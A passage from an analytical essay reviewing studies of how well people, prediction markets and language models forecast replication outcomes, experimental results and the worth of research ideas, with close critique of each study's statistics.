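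Two teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 of the papers. Replication Markets ran surveys and markets, while repliCATS had groups of people discuss each claim and then combined their estimates. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, scored both teams on 37 replications. Replication Markets was right on 73% and repliCATS on 68%, taking the median over several scoring methods. Both got 76% of pairs right. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives 76% and 78% for accuracy, but these figures come from the best-performing methods. With only 37 outcomes, the 73% figure could be off by about 14 points either way, so the results are too uncertain to tell which team was better.

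SCORE's machine forecasts were much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems, including a market in which simple trading programs bet against each other. The systems were designed to predict human judgments and roughly matched their distribution, but they couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that failed.

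In April 2023, one of the machine teams also let people trade alongside its programs. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained the programs on 402 earlier replications and tested the markets on 30 new ones. With only programs trading, every final price was between 0.61 and 0.76, so the markets predicted that all 30 findings would replicate, but only 17 did. They conclude that mixed markets generally matched or beat the programs, and the mixed markets' average error was slightly lower (0.45 compared with 0.47). But with 0.50 as the cutoff, the mixed markets predicted only 16 findings correctly, compared with 17 for the programs alone. People trading alone were right on 9 of 15.

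The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in which teams could use any automated method, including language models and agents, to estimate the probability that each claim would replicate. The outcomes were unpublished, so a model couldn't have seen them in training (*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, 2025). In the first round, all ten teams had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score from answering 50% every time.

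Fifteen teams entered the second round, this time with the first round's outcomes to learn from, and all of them beat 0.25, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. In the final round, which used replications of health behaviour research, 8 of 15 teams did. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* also compares the claims that the teams rated highest and lowest:

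| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Top-rated fifth that replicated | Bottom-rated fifth that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Automated methods went from almost no skill to a useful amount within a year, although these results count only each team's best set of forecasts, which somewhat overstates the teams' skill. The organisers want scores consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on such forecasts. For comparison, Chandrashekar and colleagues' human market scored 0.22 on its 28 findings.

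The p-value rule would have scored just under 0.20 on Gordon and colleagues' findings if it had forecast a 74% chance of replication for strong results and 28% for the rest. This calculation favors the rule, because both rates come from the findings it is scored on. Teams in the competition received p-values whenever they were available and still failed in the first round. P-values are probably less informative about SCORE's claims, many of which come from surveys and economic data instead of laboratory experiments.

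### Other tests of language models

Researchers can have a model play a study's participants instead of asking it for a forecast. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which models answered a study's questions many times and the researchers checked whether the original effect appeared in the answers. Some effects that had replicated with people appeared, but those that had failed to replicate rarely did. Small open models did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The approach may work for questionnaires, but it is of little use for research whose subjects are not people.

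Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had a language model reanalyse the data from published studies. Where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for human analysts. This tests whether an analysis holds up on the same data, which is different from replication. A higher rate of agreement isn't necessarily better, because some of the original conclusions may depend on questionable analysis choices, and a good judge should disagree with those more often.

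### A market on research assessments

One market covered research quality rather than replicability. Every few years the UK grades its university departments in a national exercise that helps determine their funding. Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, invited chemists to bet on the 2014 grades of 33 chemistry departments. Each department had eight contracts, one for each range of possible scores.

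Market forecasts correlated with the actual scores at 0.71, and the same traders' average survey answers correlated at 0.80. The departments' scores from the previous exercise, in 2008, did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.84, so the traders added little to what anyone could look up. The market did relatively better when only the order of the departments counted, with rank correlations of 0.83 for the market, 0.80 for the survey and 0.79 for the old scores.

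Even a perfect forecast would have shown only that traders could predict an expert panel's verdict. The panel assessed past work. Departments could choose which staff to submit, so some of the variation in scores reflected strategy as well as quality.

### Thin trading, selection and cost

Only 16 people traded in Munafo and colleagues' market, and half of the departments had four traders or fewer. Two departments had none, so their forecasts stayed at the starting value of 2.75 on a four-point scale. The market had smaller errors than the survey partly because this arbitrary starting value was close to many departments' scores. When few people trade, a market's forecasts can therefore be more or less accurate than its traders' own judgments. The psychology and economics markets in Gordon and colleagues' data were busier, with 26 to 193 trades per finding. About 65% of the eventual reduction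 in error came within the first hour, so a short market would probably capture most of what traders know.

Replication teams mostly picked papers from leading journals, and only ones they could afford to replicate, so the findings in these markets are not a random sample of research. The studies Chandrashekar and colleagues used were classics with a median of 1,039 citations, so some forecasters may have known their reputations. The SCORE teams made forecasts about thousands of papers but could check only a few dozen of those forecasts.

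The main expense is repeating the studies to settle the bets. Dreber and colleagues gave 92 active traders $100 each, which came to only about $210 per finding, but every study also had to be repeated. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a decision market, in which the prices help determine which studies to replicate. Their paper, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, reports replications of 26 online experiments with an average of 1,018 participants, 3.5 times as many as the originals had. Another way to save money, which Dreber and colleagues suggest, is to open markets on many findings and replicate a random few. Random selection also avoids the selective labels that would result if a funder replicated only the findings with the lowest prices.

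Replications can also give the wrong answer. A replication with a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size has only about a 37% chance if the true effect is half as large. In SCORE, the average effect in the replications was less than half the original. A trader who correctly believes an effect is real but small may therefore lose a bet that it will replicate. To reduce this problem, later projects used larger samples, which raised the cost further.

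### Credible findings and worthwhile questions

These studies show that people can judge a finding's credibility better than chance, and that examiners can score those judgments against a clear outcome. This skill matters for choosing research because a laboratory that builds on a false result can waste years. The chance that an effect is real is also part of what Hamming meant by having a reasonable way to attack a problem.

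But a forecast of replication doesn't measure how much a true finding matters. Suppose a director must choose between a project with a 90% chance of a result worth 1 and a project with a 10% chance of a result worth 20. A good forecaster would correctly judge the first project nine times as likely to work, but the second is worth more than twice as much on average.

Dreber and colleagues' estimates suggest that this conflict is common. They used market prices and each study's statistical power to work out how likely each hypothesis was before anyone tested it. The median was 9%, rising to 56% after the original result. They suggest that leading journals prefer surprising findings, which are less likely to be true but more interesting if they are. In a 2015 blog post with the same title as their paper, *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, the statistician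 Andrew Gelman objects that the "probability of being true" generally has no real meaning for such hypotheses. If he is right, the 9% figure means little, but the prices are still meaningful as forecasts of whether a particular replication will produce a significant result.

Forecasters could also see the original results, unlike a director choosing among proposals or someone forecasting a new experiment. The strongest single clue, the p-value, doesn't exist until the work is done. None of these studies looked at whether the best forecasters also chose better projects of their own, although researchers could have tested this directly by surveying the forecasters' later work.

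## Forecasting the results of experiments

Forecasting a new experiment is closer to a director's job than forecasting a replication is. The judge reads only a plan, or descriptions of two competing methods, and predicts what will happen. Social scientists have collected such forecasts from their colleagues for years. In more recent tests, language models forecast experiments in machine learning, where researchers can run hundreds of experiments to check the forecasts.

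### Forecasts by social scientists

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and nonexperts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 different incentives, some financial and some psychological. Among the experts, accuracy did not correlate with citations, academic rank, field or experience with similar settings. Experts as a group were more accurate than nonexperts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives. Someone choosing which incentive to try needs only the ranking, so expertise would not have helped with that choice.

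Averaging helped much more than seniority. The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Part of this gain is automatic, because the squared error of an average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. For example, if two people forecast 2 and 8 and the answer is 6, their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. Their average forecast is 5, with a squared error of 1, and the difference of 9 is the variance. But this guarantees only that the average does better than a typical forecaster. The average can beat nearly all of them only if their errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out.

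The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where people forecast the results of planned studies, received over 53,000 forecasts from more than 4,700 people on its first 100 projects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared forecasts with results for the 66 projects that had results. The average forecast was again a good guide to the actual effect. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate, although DellaVigna and Pope had found confidence to be a somewhat useful sign of accuracy.

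People who forecast one study well also tended to forecast others well, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identify a group of "superforecasters". This consistency is better evidence of personal skill than scientists' stable citation records. The forecasters didn't run the experiments, so a well-funded laboratory or a famous name couldn't have improved their scores.

Forecasters also expected larger effects than the studies found. DellaVigna and Vivalt point out that such forecasts influence the statistical power of experiments. A team that expects an effect twice its true size will recruit only a quarter of the participants it needs.

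### Early tests of language models

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments, then predicted each effect by comparing its answers across conditions. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. Accuracy remained high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.85 corresponds to 82% accuracy at picking the larger of two effects. But most of those pairs would compare effects from different experiments, while a researcher usually has to choose between versions of the same one.

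Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts in neuroscience with BrainBench, described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took recent abstracts and made a second version of each, changing the findings but keeping the background and methods. Neuroscientists had to pick the original. A language model's pick was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Models averaged 81% accuracy, neuroscientists 63%, and a model with extra training on neuroscience 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. Both people and models were more often right when they were more confident.

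These scores probably overstate the models' ability to forecast. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, so its opening sentences often lead up to that result, whereas a real research plan contains no such hints. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, so success on the test doesn't require anything like human reading. Success may come from regularities in how brains work or in how neuroscientists write, and the reversed-text result fits either explanation.

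### Predicting which AI method works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, avoided this problem by using separate descriptions of two methods, neither of which included results. They built their test as follows:

1. A language model read papers from leading AI conferences and extracted the methods that each paper compared, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. It then summarised each method without its results.
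2. The team paired only methods compared in the same paper, because scores from different papers may depend on different settings. The winner was the method that did better on most of the benchmarks, with at least three per pair.
3. Every test pair included at least one method published after 1 June 2024, the cutoff for GPT-4.1's training data. Student annotators corrected the 1,585 test pairs over four rounds of checks, and the rate of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.
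4. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs. They also gave it a search tool that found and summarised related papers from before the cutoff.

The resulting system got 77.0% of pairs right, while GPT-4.1 with the same search tool but no fine-tuning got 51.9%. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before answering, did about as well as the untuned GPT-4.1. A version fine-tuned on written reasoning instead of the bare answers got 48.0%, probably because most of the reasoning came from a model that couldn't yet do the task.

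Wen and colleagues describe the untuned models as no better than random guessing, but this depends on the scoring. They showed each pair in both orders and, like Tong and colleagues, gave credit only if the model was right both times. This lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%, unless the guesser sticks to one answer per pair. If they had shown each pair once, in random order, the untuned GPT-4.1 would have scored between 52% and 76%, and the tuned system between 77% and 88.5%. Position bias may therefore have hidden considerable skill in the untuned model.

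### Tests for shortcuts

A system might get most pairs right by always picking the newer method, because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to older ones and may put more effort into tuning their own. Wen and colleagues checked for this by comparing their system's accuracy on pairs in which the newer method won and pairs in which it lost, and found little difference. A system that always picked the newer method would have got every pair in the second group wrong. Their system slightly favoured longer descriptions, but it still did well when the team added the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods.

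They also used a language model to look for shortcuts they hadn't thought of. They gave it small samples of the methods the system had preferred and rejected, and it generated possible differences between them, such as the preferred methods using more advanced mathematics. This produced 289 usable suggestions. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the suggested feature favoured the winner and 68.5% of pairs where it favoured the loser. For 34 of the features, accuracy on pairs of the second kind was below 62%. These features mostly concerned a preference for complex or specialised methods.

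The gap of almost 13 points suggests that the system responds to some of these features, though no single one explains its success. Several weak cues together might explain more, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They could have tested it by training a simple statistical model on features such as length, age and complexity and seeing how close it came to 77%. Their best evidence against an easy shortcut is that fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

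### Experts and unpublished ideas

To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs on five topics in language processing and recruited five researchers for each topic. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). These pairs were probably harder than average, since the system did much worse on them than on the full test. Each score is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Two equally good judges whose mistakes were unrelated would show a gap this large about one time in eight, so the system's advantage is likely but not certain.

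Averaging forecasts helped greatly in social science, but voting didn't help here, apparently because the experts had little common knowledge to pool. An expert's answer matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this to the agreement between committees at NeurIPS, but each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises the figure. If five people answered by flipping coins, each would match the group's majority 69% of the time on average.

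Wen and colleagues also report a human "ceiling" of 60.0%, which they got by keeping only the best expert on each topic, chosen by their scores on the same pairs. This is a poor estimate of what good experts can do. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five random guessers would score about 69% on average.

The team also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas from a study in which researchers carried out ideas written by people and by an AI model. Each idea was compared with an existing baseline method. Excluding ties, the system got 21 of 33 pairs right (63.6%). The ideas had never been online, so the system's model couldn't have seen the results.

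However, with only 33 pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 47% to 78%. Random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time. Reliably distinguishing 63.6% from 50% would take about 105 pairs, but carrying out each idea took researchers over 100 hours on average. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many of the 33 comparisons the baseline won. If it won about 21, always choosing it would have done just as well as the system.

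### A larger test built from leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two research ideas will score better on a benchmark. It uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards for language processing, and compares each pair on one benchmark rather than by a majority of several. A model must answer correctly with the ideas shown in both orders, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-5 scored 61.1%. The small Qwen3-8B scored 25.3% before fine-tuning and 77.1% after.

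The tuned model did better when one method was far ahead of the other, as we'd expect if it can judge methods. It got 70.9% of the closest pairs right and about 85% of the rest. GPT-5 didn't do better on easier pairs. It got 61.9% of the closest pairs right and 56.0% of those furthest apart, although there were only 91 pairs in the latter group.

Shortcuts are a bigger concern here than in Wen and colleagues' test because leaderboards cover many years and newer methods usually rank higher. Most of the trained models favoured newer methods on the easiest pairs, and one sometimes justified its choice by calling a method "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. The training and test methods also come from the same period, and often from the same leaderboards, so a model could learn from the training results which kinds of method won in that period.

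The models lost much of their advantage on other data. On 705 pairs from outside language processing, all from 2024 or later, the tuned Qwen3-8B scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the same tuned model scored 63.4%, and another version that had also been trained by trial and error scored 67.5%. These scores are well above the 25% expected from random guessing, so some of what the models learned transfers.

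### Models from 2026

Newer models can forecast machine-learning experiments without special training. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 pairs of programs that AI agents had written while trying to improve a machine-learning system. A model acting as judge had to predict which program would lead to the better result, including through later revisions. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored between 64.7% and 67.4%, where guessing gets 50%. Accuracy rose only to 69.4% when a language model read all three models' reasoning and made the final choice. These experiments are easy to scale down, and letting the judge run small pilot experiments helped more than combining the models' reasoning. Five minutes of pilots raised accuracy to 78.5%, and four hours raised it to 84.0%.

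In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how much a score would move, as well as in which direction. Three models proposed and carried out changes to working solutions for eight old data-science competitions, and five models predicted the new scores for 269 of these changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the outcomes, equivalent to 75% accuracy at picking the better of two changes. The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36.

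Those scores would probably be lower in ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues wanted a wide spread of outcomes, so half of the changes they asked for were meant to make the solution worse, whereas researchers in a laboratory choose among ideas that are all meant to help. The competitions are also public, so the models were probably trained on text about what worked in them.

Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that, on average, the actual change was about 0.8 points for every point that Opus 5.5 predicted, and 0.6 to 0.7 points for the other four models. By this measure, which is the one that matters for choosing experiments, the models overestimate the effects of changes, as people do in social science. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate these effects, because large actual changes went with smaller predicted ones. But that pattern would appear with any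 sensible forecaster who can't foresee everything.

Experience with the particular system makes forecasts much more accurate. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings and, in five of them, tested how well Claude Opus 5 could rank new experiments by outcome. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the actual outcomes was 0.51 when it used only general knowledge and 0.77 when it could also read records of earlier experiments in the same setting. These correlations are equivalent to ordering about 68% and 79% of pairs correctly. In one setting, they compared 13 models, and the worst model with records did better than the best model without them.

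They also compared the model with crude rules, which most of these tests don't do. Two standard statistical methods that used the same records averaged 0.56 and 0.60, better than Opus 5 without the records but much worse than Opus 5 with them. In one case, one of the statistical methods predicted that a variant of an optimiser called Muon would help, because other variants mostly had in earlier experiments. But the system being tested already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse, even without the records.

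| Test | Scoring | Models without special help | Models with help | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | Pairs | 81% | 86%, extra training | 63% |
| Wen and colleagues, all pairs | Both orders | 52% | 77%, fine-tuning and search | – |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Both orders for the model, one for people | – | 64%, fine-tuning and search | 49% |
| Mule and colleagues | Both orders | 61% | 77%, fine-tuning | – |
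| Foster and colleagues | Pairs | 65–67% | 84%, pilot experiments | – |
| Bansal and colleagues | Converted from correlation | 62–75% | – | – |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Converted from correlation | 68% | 79%, past records | – |

Because the tasks differ so much, the table can't show how fast models are improving. *TasteVal* (2026) provides a better comparison by testing old and new models on the same 1,173 experiments. Models saw the earlier experiments in each run, with their scores, and predicted the next score. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61 on the benchmark's scale. Repeated runs of the same experiments showed that random variation would give even a perfect forecaster an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two errors. Forecasting error has fallen steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, by about 0.05 a year. None of these 2026 forecasting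 tests reports how well people do.

### Likely success and informative experiments

Most of these tests measure whether a judge can predict which method will score higher on a given benchmark. The judge's score doesn't depend on whether the benchmark matters. In Wen and colleagues' test, it doesn't depend on the margin either, so correctly picking a method that wins narrowly on four benchmarks out of five counts as much as picking one that wins on all five by a wide margin.

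The tests also don't measure what researchers would learn from the result. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, note that people often judge a new result by how surprising it is, and that the result then changes their views. They want researchers to collect forecasts before a study, partly to record what people believed beforehand. *TasteVal* makes the related point that a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it, and can spend the computing budget on experiments whose outcomes are uncertain.

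An experiment is valuable when its result could change a decision, and surprise alone doesn't guarantee that. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, a change to a system that identifies dog breeds improved its score by one standard deviation, although Opus 5.5 had predicted that the score would fall by even more than that. The improvement may be partly luck, since the team ran each change only once, and researchers might learn nothing from it about other systems.

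Suppose a laboratory is preparing a large training run that will gain 10 points with its usual optimiser. A new optimiser would gain 40 points if its advantage holds at large scale and nothing if it doesn't, and the laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that it will hold. The new optimiser's expected gain is only 8 points, so without more information the laboratory would keep the old one. It has time for one experiment first:

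- Tuning the old optimiser has a 90% chance of adding 1 point, for an expected benefit of 0.9 points.
- A medium-sized trial of the new optimiser has a 20% chance of success. If the trial reliably shows what will happen at large scale, success would lead the laboratory to switch and gain 30 extra points, for an expected benefit of 6 points.

The trial will probably fail, but it is worth more than six times as much as the tuning. The tuning would still be the right answer on a test of which experiment is more likely to succeed.

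The laboratory still needs good forecasts to make this choice. If the new optimiser had only a 2% chance of working, the trial would be worth 0.6 points and the tuning would be the better experiment. A pairwise test can't show whether a judge can tell a 20% chance from a 2% chance, because the tuning is more likely to succeed in both cases.

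## Rating research ideas and then carrying them out

Experts can also rate an idea as a whole instead of forecasting a particular result. In a blind rating study, they score written proposals for qualities such as novelty, feasibility and excitement without knowing which person or AI model wrote them. Such ratings are easy to collect, but they are opinions about projects that don't exist yet, so some researchers have had the rated ideas carried out to test the ratings.

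### Blind ratings of human and AI ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from people and from a language model. They recruited 104 language-processing researchers, of whom 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them (24 did both). All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, because such projects need little computing. The study worked as follows:

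1. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as reducing bias, and had ten days to write a proposal. Writers received $300 each, and the five with the best-rated ideas got another $1,000.
2. For every human idea, an AI system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. The system read related papers, generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. For a third group, Si picked the system's best ideas by hand.
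3. All proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts could then do no better than chance at telling human ideas from AI ideas.
4. Two to four reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
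| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both groups of AI ideas beat the human ideas on novelty in all three statistical tests that Si and colleagues ran. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could be due to chance.

The comparison favoured the AI system in one respect, because it set the system's best ideas against people's ordinary ones. The system's entries were the best of about 200 distinct ideas per topic, while 37 of the 49 human writers came up with their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their submission only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

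Reviewers also gave feasibility almost no weight. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Hamming, by contrast, refused to call a problem important unless he could see a way to attack it.

Reviewers often disagreed about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked these picks against the other half's scores. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 71.9% on the same measure for ICLR 2024 submissions. Under the normal model, these figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1 and 0.4 between the halves. Agreement can be higher when raters discuss their disagreements and the examiner keeps only confident verdicts, as Baig and colleagues did with AI safety proposals.

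Si and colleagues also tested five language-model judges on the top and bottom quarters. The best got 53.3% right and the worst 43.3%, and the researchers concluded that models can't yet evaluate ideas reliably. But the percentages fit a test with 60 ideas, on which the judges got between 26 and 32 right. A test that small can't show that any of the judges was worse than the human reviewers or better than guessing.

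### Carrying out the ideas

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. They assigned 19 a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, then scored the papers and code.

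| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution, but lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on every measure. With only 43 projects, their final deficit could be due to chance.

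Random assignment matters because researchers who choose their own projects tend to pick the promising ones, and stronger researchers may pick better. A difference in results could then come from the people rather than the ideas. Here the researchers chose only their topics and were each randomly assigned an idea. The design also avoids selective labels, because researchers carried out ideas whether or not the first reviewers had liked them.

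Chance still left some differences between the groups. The researchers with AI ideas had more publications (a median of 11, compared with 5) and knew their topics slightly better, but they spent about 19 fewer hours on the work. Reviewers saw no difference in the quality of the code or in how faithfully the projects followed the original ideas. Dropouts are a larger worry, because some of the 66 researchers who signed up didn't finish. Only one left because the idea was too vague to carry out. The rest gave personal reasons, but those reasons may have mattered more to researchers who had been given a dull idea.

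Part of the fall probably came from lucky ratings in the first round of reviews. The AI ideas in the follow-up had averaged 6.0 for effectiveness in that round, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study. The human ideas had averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all human ideas. If two reviewers' ratings of the same idea correlate at 0.1, an average of two or three ratings has a reliability of only about 0.2, so about four fifths of these differences from the full sets should disappear with new reviewers. That would account for roughly 0.6 of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' falls in effectiveness, leaving about two thirds unexplained.

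Si and colleagues found an explanation in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers who read only the proposals often assumed that a method would work, and one wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed weak baselines, heavy computing requirements and poorly designed experiments, which the first group had rarely mentioned. Some AI proposals included impressive but impractical plans, such as hiring native speakers of many languages to judge a model's answers. Researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic scoring in six projects based on AI ideas and in none based on human ideas, but leaving out those six didn't change the main result.

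First-round ratings also failed to predict which projects within each group would turn out better. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement scores on AI ideas it was −0.32, meaning that ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each group had only about 20 ideas, so each correlation has a standard error of more than 0.2. The ratings were also too noisy to produce a high correlation. Suppose the first ratings had a reliability of 0.2 and the reviewers of finished projects correlated with each other at 0.3, as conference reviewers do. Even if an idea's quality fully determined the quality of the finished project, the two sets of average scores would correlate at only about 0.36. So although the study shows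 that experts overrated one kind of idea, it can't show that they are unable to pick good ones.

### Reviewers of finished work are raters too

One objection is that the follow-up compares one set of opinions with another instead of with an outcome, and the novelty scores support it. Carrying out an idea doesn't make it less original, yet the AI ideas lost a full point for novelty and the human ideas lost nothing. The second reviewers may have found earlier work that the first group missed, or poor results may have lowered their opinion of the whole project.

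The second reviewers still had better evidence. When they scored effectiveness, they could see from the results whether the method beat established baselines, while the first reviewers had to guess. Effectiveness is therefore the most informative of the four scores. It fell by almost two points for the AI ideas and barely changed for the human ideas. An examiner can also avoid raters by using the benchmark results directly, as Wen and colleagues did when they tested their forecasting system on ideas from this study. But neither the reviews nor the benchmarks show whether a project influenced later research, and an idea that needs a year of work will look bad after three months.

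### What scientists find interesting

Most of the raters in these two studies were early in their careers and worked in one field. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, instead surveyed research group leaders, whose job includes choosing projects. They built SciMuse, a system that uses GPT-4 to suggest collaborations between two researchers based on their recent papers. Then 110 group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organisation, rated 4,451 suggestions for their own work from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting).

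The average rating was 2.40, and the most common was 1. About a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. In a small blind comparison, six group leaders in physics-related fields gave similar ratings to ideas from doctoral students (2.47), GPT-4 (2.50) and GPT-5.2 (2.58). The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet access, so the comparison doesn't test the best that people can do.

For two thirds of the suggestions, SciMuse gave GPT-4 a pair of scientific concepts to combine, one from each researcher's field. The pairs came from a map of concepts that appear together in any of 58 million papers. Some pairs were random. Others were chosen because another model predicted they would attract many citations, and the ideas based on these were rated slightly lower (2.35 compared with 2.45). That gap could be chance, but ideas that used heavily cited concepts also had higher predicted citations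 and appealed less to group leaders.

Gu and Krenn then tested whether models could predict which ideas would get a 4 or 5. GPT-4o compared pairs of ideas, with the titles of the evaluators' papers as background, and its ranking placed a high-rated idea above a lower-rated one 67.4% of the time. The figure for GPT-3.5 was 60.4%. A small neural network that used only the concepts' positions and citations in the map, not the ideas' text, got 63.2%. The group leaders had rated about half of the network's top choices 4 or 5, twice the share among all ideas.

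Some of this accuracy may have little to do with the ideas. Some group leaders give higher ratings than others. The same leaders rated the ideas used to train and test the network, so it could have learned which fields had generous raters. Group leaders also preferred collaborations close to their own research. Comparing only ideas rated by the same person would remove the effect of generous raters, but not the effect of this preference.

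Gu and Krenn treat interest as enough curiosity to give an idea further thought, which is different from a willingness to spend money on it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked about willingness directly. They had language models propose hypotheses for the questions behind recent preprints, and 5,259 of the preprints' authors provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Whether a scientist wanted to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how likely it seemed to be true, which counted more than twice as much as novelty or feasibility. The scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own.

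This is nearly the reverse of what Si and colleagues found in 2024, when reviewers' overall scores correlated with novelty but not with feasibility. The fields differ, and Bao and colleagues' participants knew that the hypotheses came from AI. But people may well reward originality when they grade someone else's idea and prefer ideas that are more likely to succeed when they would do the work themselves. If so, a rating study can favour bold or safe ideas depending on which question the raters are asked.

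### Designs and questions in political science

An overall rating also mixes the choice of a question with the plan for answering it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) scored the two separately, using a test called SnyderBench, named after Hall's adviser, the political economist James Snyder. They gave 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste, then had each write 15 proposals to study cause and effect in American politics.

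Graders then saw pairs of proposals, one from a model and one condensed from a highly cited paper by Snyder, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach us more about something important in American politics if nobody knew the answers yet.

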